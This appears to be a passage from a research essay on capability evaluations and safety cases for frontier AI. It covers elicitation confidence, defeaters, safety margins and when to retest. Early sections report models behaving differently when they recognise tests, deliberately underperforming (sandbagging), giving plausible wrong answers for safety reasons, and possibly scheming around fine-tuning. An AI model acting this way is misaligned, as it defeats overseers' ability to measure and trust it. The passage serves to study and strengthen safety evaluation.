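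Counting a model's written remarks about being tested also misses any awareness it doesn't mention. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests and treats the count as a lower bound. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that leaves a marker in its output when it recognises a test, so researchers can find cases where it recognised the test but didn't mention it in its written reasoning.

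It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, so suspecting a test had apparently improved its behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI added a milder caution to Astra's system card on 9 September, advising readers to consider the absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

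Most of this research concerns how models behave, and it applies only partly to tests of what they can do. A capture-the-flag exercise is obviously a test, and it does no harm for the model to recognise this if it still tries. The relevant evidence of deliberate underperformance is a lower score when the model thinks the result will count against it.

Scores alone can sometimes reveal deliberate underperformance. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and has less than a one in 5,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A model that scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a model may underperform without scoring below chance.

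A better approach is to measure the same skill with and without a reason to hide it. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model harmless data-analysis questions but tells it that they measure its ability to falsify research, and that a high score will lead to training that removes this ability. Since the questions are harmless, testers can also ask them without the threat and compare the scores. A lower score with the threat would show that the model is willing to deliberately underperform, but not that it did so on any particular dangerous-capability test.

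The most immediate concern may be the wrong answers that Jang and colleagues' models gave for safety reasons. When OpenAI counts refusals as successes, it allows for open refusals, but it would still count a plausible wrong answer as a failure. A helpful-only version might not solve this either, since refusal training recovered nothing from Cedar or Oak. A developer that has correct worked answers to similar questions can fine-tune the model on a few of them and see whether its score on the rest goes up.

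## How much confidence can evidence of good elicitation justify?

If a developer fine-tunes a model on a few correct worked answers and its score on the remaining questions stays low, this is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. A simple probability model gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let e be the probability that the elicitation would reveal the capability if the model had it. Assume that a model without the capability never passes. A failed test can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the capability and the elicitation misses it, which has probability p(1 − e), or the model lacks it, which has probability 1 − p. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability is:

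p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)]

The values below are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

| Probability before the test (p) | After failure, e = 0.5 | After failure, e = 0.9 | After failure, e = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% | 4% |

The same elicitation gives less reassurance as models get closer to a threshold, because p rises. A developer needs an e of about 0.96 to bring the probability down from 20% to 1%, but about 0.99 to bring it down from 50% to 1%.

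In practice nobody knows e, so a developer has to average over the possibilities. Suppose p is 20%, and e is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 because the team either did a good job or missed something basic. The average chance of missing the capability is then 40%, and if the model fails the test, the probability that it has the capability is still about 9%. That is much closer to the result for e = 0.5 than for e = 0.9. It is more useful to rule out a botched test than to improve one that is already good. Raising the bad case from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower the 9% to about 6%, whereas raising the good case from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it only to about 8%.

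### What the evidence says about e

Most evidence about elicitation makes the bad case less likely but doesn't give a value for e. A transcript review can rule out a common bug, and a written record can show that the team tried fine-tuning.

Planting abilities in copies of the model comes closest to measuring e directly. If a team recovers 18 of 20 planted abilities, the estimate of e is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.99. If p is 20%, the probability after a failed test could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7%. To show with 95% confidence that e is at least 0.99, the team would have to recover about 300 abilities out of 300, and these would have to be as hard to find as natural ones. A value that high currently seems very hard to defend.

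High confidence after a test may also have little to do with the test. Suppose p is only 2% and the elicitation is poor, with an e of 0.3. If the model then fails the test, the developer can truthfully report 98.6% confidence that it lacks the capability, but the developer was already 98% confident. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes measures that avoid this problem by comparing the probability of a claim before and after the evidence. The simplest is the difference between the two, which here is 0.6 percentage points.

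### Which kinds of evidence share blind spots?

A second test with an e of 0.5 lowers the 11% in the table to about 6% if its misses are independent of the first test's. If the second test catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the probability falls only to 9%. If both tests miss the same things, the probability stays at 11%, however carefully the team carried out the second test.

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, notes that pieces of evidence of the same type have weaknesses in common. This is true of elicitation evidence, and some evidence of different types overlaps too:

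| Evidence | Added evidence | What both could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript review by one AI reader | Review by another AI reader | Subtle faults, and anything that leaves no trace in the transcript |
| The developer's test | An outsider's rerun with the same scaffold | Every fault in the scaffold |
| A full written record | An audit against guidelines | Good methods that neither the team nor the guidelines' authors thought of |
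| A search for better prompts | A search for better scaffolds | A model that is holding back |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Fresh elicitation by an outside team | Skills nobody can demonstrate, and attackers' secret methods |

The last pair probably overlaps least, because the two teams have different people, software and methods. But if both teams learned their methods from the same papers, they will share some gaps.

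Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence (E₂) adds to a first (E₁) in support of a claim (C):

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

In words, the new evidence helps most if it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but expected if the claim is true.

Suppose that after a clean transcript review, a reader is 70% confident that the developer did not seriously underelicit its model. A similar AI reader then goes through the same transcripts and also finds nothing. If this would happen 95% of the time even with serious underelicitation, confidence rises only to 71%. Suppose instead that a skilled outside team builds its own scaffold and fails to beat the score, which would happen 40% of the time with serious underelicitation. Confidence then rises to 85%. (Both calculations assume that neither check would find anything if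 the developer's elicitation was good.)

### Confidence in a whole safety case

Elicitation is only one premise of an inability argument, so doubts about it add to doubts about the tasks, the threshold and the attackers. Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how such doubts combine in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. They used Assurance 2.0, a general method for safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) developed in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. An assessor first checks the logic and the weight of the evidence, then looks for defeaters, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

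Confidence in the conclusion can be calculated from confidence in the premises in two ways under this method. One multiplies the probabilities of the premises, which assumes that they are independent. The other adds up the probabilities that each premise is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound even if the premises are not independent.

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of the template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. They gave the three main premises invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for some doubt about the supporting assumptions. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the claim, while adding up the doubts left zero confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven components,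 since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

They did this for the template's monitoring branch, not its elicitation branch, but the same arithmetic applies to any chain of premises. With p at 20% and e at 0.9, the 2.4% chance that a model that failed the test has the capability uses up nearly half of a 5% allowance for doubt. The rest has to cover doubt about everything else in the argument.

For the elicitation branch, Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely each defeater is to hold:

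| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| D8.1: evaluators can't see all the improvements other people have made | 62% |
| D8.2: attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| D8.3: the model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

These figures come from a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The 50 "experts" were all copies of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles, such as economist or futurist. Their estimates varied by only a few points over ten repetitions, so the procedure is repeatable. But copies of one model share most of their blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be. Barrett and colleagues also tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found it better calibrated than the site's own forecasts.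 However, Metaculus questions have public answers, while there is usually no public answer to whether an attacker has a secret dataset.

If the three defeaters were independent and any one of them were enough to invalidate the elicitation claim, these estimates would give the claim about an 8% chance of holding. But a defeater can be true and still have too small an effect to invalidate the claim. For example, an attacker may well have better training data than the evaluator but gain only two points from it, when the model is fifteen points below the threshold. Barrett and colleagues also expect that developers could remove or reduce most of the template's defeaters with more work.

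The estimates are more useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to hold and take little effort to investigate. By that standard, a developer might begin with D8.1, since checking public leaderboards takes much less effort than finding out what data a state has. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) similarly uses confidence figures to find the parts of an argument where more confidence would most improve the conclusion.

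### Why safety engineers distrust the numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods of this general kind for NASA. They looked for small changes to the inventors' own examples that would make a method give an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three this way because they had no suitable example to work from.

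One common fault was that a method could hide missing or contrary evidence. Some of the methods use weighted averages, which could hide a serious failure in elicitation. Suppose a reviewer gives a developer 90% for each of its prompts, tools, budget and fine-tuning, but 0% for its instructions because a bug cut them off in every run. With equal weights, the average is 72%, even though the test is worthless.

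Graydon and Holloway also found that only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support. The evidence for one was an experiment with 31 master's students, and the evidence for the other was a survey that asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of the method.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid these problems because it applies probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a check for soundness, and it combines them conservatively. Multiplying avoids the fault in the averaging example, since a single zero makes the whole product zero, but it doesn't improve the probabilities being multiplied. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons. The same caution applies to the formula with p and e, which can help a developer choose between a second transcript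 review and an outside team but can't establish that the risk is 2.4%.

Practitioners, too, seem sceptical of quantitative methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Diemert and colleagues found that they mostly relied on reviews, searches for defeaters, and checklists. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but it covered people whose job is to make these judgements. Rushby (2024) treats probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence, along with logical soundness, challenges from critics and remaining risks.

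### Removing doubts one by one

An older approach avoids probabilities. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, propose listing the reasons to doubt a claim and removing them one at a time. They distinguish three types of defeater, which are easy to apply to the claim that a model can't break into a network:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, another team gets the model to break in.
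- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the agent never received its full instructions.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its link to the claim. For example, the model really did fail the test, but attackers will be able to fine-tune it.

Goodenough and colleagues regard a test result as meaningless until someone explains which doubts it removes. It is useful to ask the same of evidence about elicitation. A developer that reports 10,000 runs with the same scaffold has ruled out bad luck as an explanation for the model's performance, but the scaffold may still be bad.

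They express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. In their example, about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear, four of six doubts are removed. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objects to doing arithmetic with such counts. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who formalised the idea, meant them as ranks. He ordered the tests by how likely each was to prove a hypothesis false, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed four tests was better supported than one that passed three, but nobody could say by how much, or compare its support with that of a hypothesis in another field.

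Without that ordering, the count of removed doubts can mislead. One developer might remove five of six doubts, all minor ones about prompt wording, and leave one about deliberate underperformance. Another might remove only two of three, but may have dealt with the doubt that mattered most. Goodenough and colleagues partly accept this point, since they care less about the total than about which doubts remain. A reader of a safety case should therefore ask for the list of doubts.

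Graydon also explains why repetition has limited value in Cohen's system. A scientist tested whether bees can tell colours apart by putting their food on blue card and checking whether they came back to it. Repeating the test might reveal a mistake in the original result, but it can't show that the bees weren't following a smell. To rule that out, the scientist has to change the smell, just as an evaluator has to change the scaffold.

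*A New Approach to creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Knight, Graydon and colleagues, 2010) suggests keeping this material in a separate "confidence argument" that accompanies the safety argument. In an inability case, the safety argument would contain the failed test, and the confidence argument would give the reasons to think a capable model would have passed. This would make it harder for a developer to present a long list of low scores with almost nothing about elicitation.

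### Lower thresholds, safety margins and false alarms

When e stays uncertain, a developer can require safeguards at a lower score, either by setting a conservative threshold or by adding a safety margin to the measured score, as METR's example protocol does. Either way, the developer will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 are dangerous, meaning that they would score at least 60% with full elicitation. These 20 would all score 65%, and the 80 harmless models would score 55%, 45%, 35% or 25%, with 20 models at each level. The actual elicitation falls short by 5 points in half of the tests, 20 points in 30% and 35 points in 20%, regardless of the type of model.

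| Score that triggers safeguards | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of models below the trigger that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0 | 11% |
| 45% | 4 | 10 | 5% |
| 30% | 0 | 36 | 0% |

Adding 15 points to every score and keeping the trigger at 60% would give the same results as lowering the trigger to 45%. If elicitation always fell short by only 5 points, the original trigger would catch all 20 dangerous models with no false alarms. Good elicitation can therefore let a developer avoid many unnecessary safeguards.

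The margin can also depend on the strength of the evidence, which seems better than a fixed margin. With a fixed margin, a careless team gets the same allowance as a careful one and is more likely to score below the threshold. If weaker evidence meant a larger margin, the developer would have a reason to give an outside team access. Someone would still have to decide how many points each kind of evidence should take off the margin, and no good method exists for that.

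False alarms can lead to safeguards that block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers, and to precautions that delay a release. Frequent false alarms may also tempt a company to raise its thresholds. But if missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as imposing safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. An e of 0.9 lowers a p of 20% only to 2.4%, so safeguards are still justified, but it lowers a p of 5% to 0.5%, which is low enough to go without them. For severe harms, then, elicitation evidence is most useful when a model was already unlikely to have the capability. A model that seems about as likely as not to be dangerous probably needs safeguards even if a good test doesn't find the capability.

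Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can instead make a weaker claim with more confidence. A developer that can't show that nobody could misuse its model might still be able to show that a novice with $1,000 probably couldn't. This is more honest than stretching the evidence, but the developer still has to deal with better-equipped attackers in some other way, such as through safeguards.

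### How long does a negative result last?

A failed test shows what people could get a model to do with the methods available at the time. Scaffolds, prompts and training data improve after release, even if the model's weights stay the same. Goodenough and colleagues raise a similar doubt in their keypad example, where a design review has no value as evidence if the design has since changed. Diemert and colleagues mention "dynamic" assurance cases, which people keep updating because new evidence can undermine a claim that once seemed true.

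An old result from a good test can become less reassuring than a new result from a mediocre one. Suppose a good test leaves a 2.4% probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and that if the model lacks it, there is a 3% chance each quarter (an invented figure) that new methods will bring it within reach. After a year, the probability is about 14%, which is higher than the 11% left by a fresh test with an e of only 0.5.

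A developer can also use the margin to estimate how long a result will remain valid. If a model scored 40% against a threshold of 50%, and new techniques add about two points a month on similar tasks, the result is valid for five months at most. But progress can also be sudden. Two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and a gain that large would eliminate most margins at once.

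It therefore makes sense to combine a fixed date, such as the six months in Anthropic's old policy, with events that trigger an earlier retest:

- Someone gets a much better result from the same model or a close relative.
- The developer adds a feature that the test lacked, such as longer memory or new tools.
- Prices fall enough for an attacker with the assumed budget to afford many more attempts.
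- Someone finds a fault in the original test, or signs that the model was holding back.
- The weights leak, or the developer starts to offer fine-tuning to customers.
- An actual misuse incident suggests that the model can do more than its score implied.

If the cost of a run falls from $10 to $1, a novice with $1,000 can make 1,000 attempts instead of 100. A change in price is easy to overlook because the model and the methods stay the same.

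The developer also has to decide what to believe between the trigger and the retest. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the system is safe. Applied strictly, this rule would leave a developer without a valid safety case whenever someone published a promising new scaffold. A quick check would make the rule more workable. If the developer has kept the old development tasks and setup, it can try the new scaffold on them, perhaps within a day, and run the full evaluation only if the score rises noticeably.

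Retesting an open-weight model after release does little good, because the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. An inability argument for such a model therefore needs a score at release that is much further below the threshold than a closed-weight model would need.
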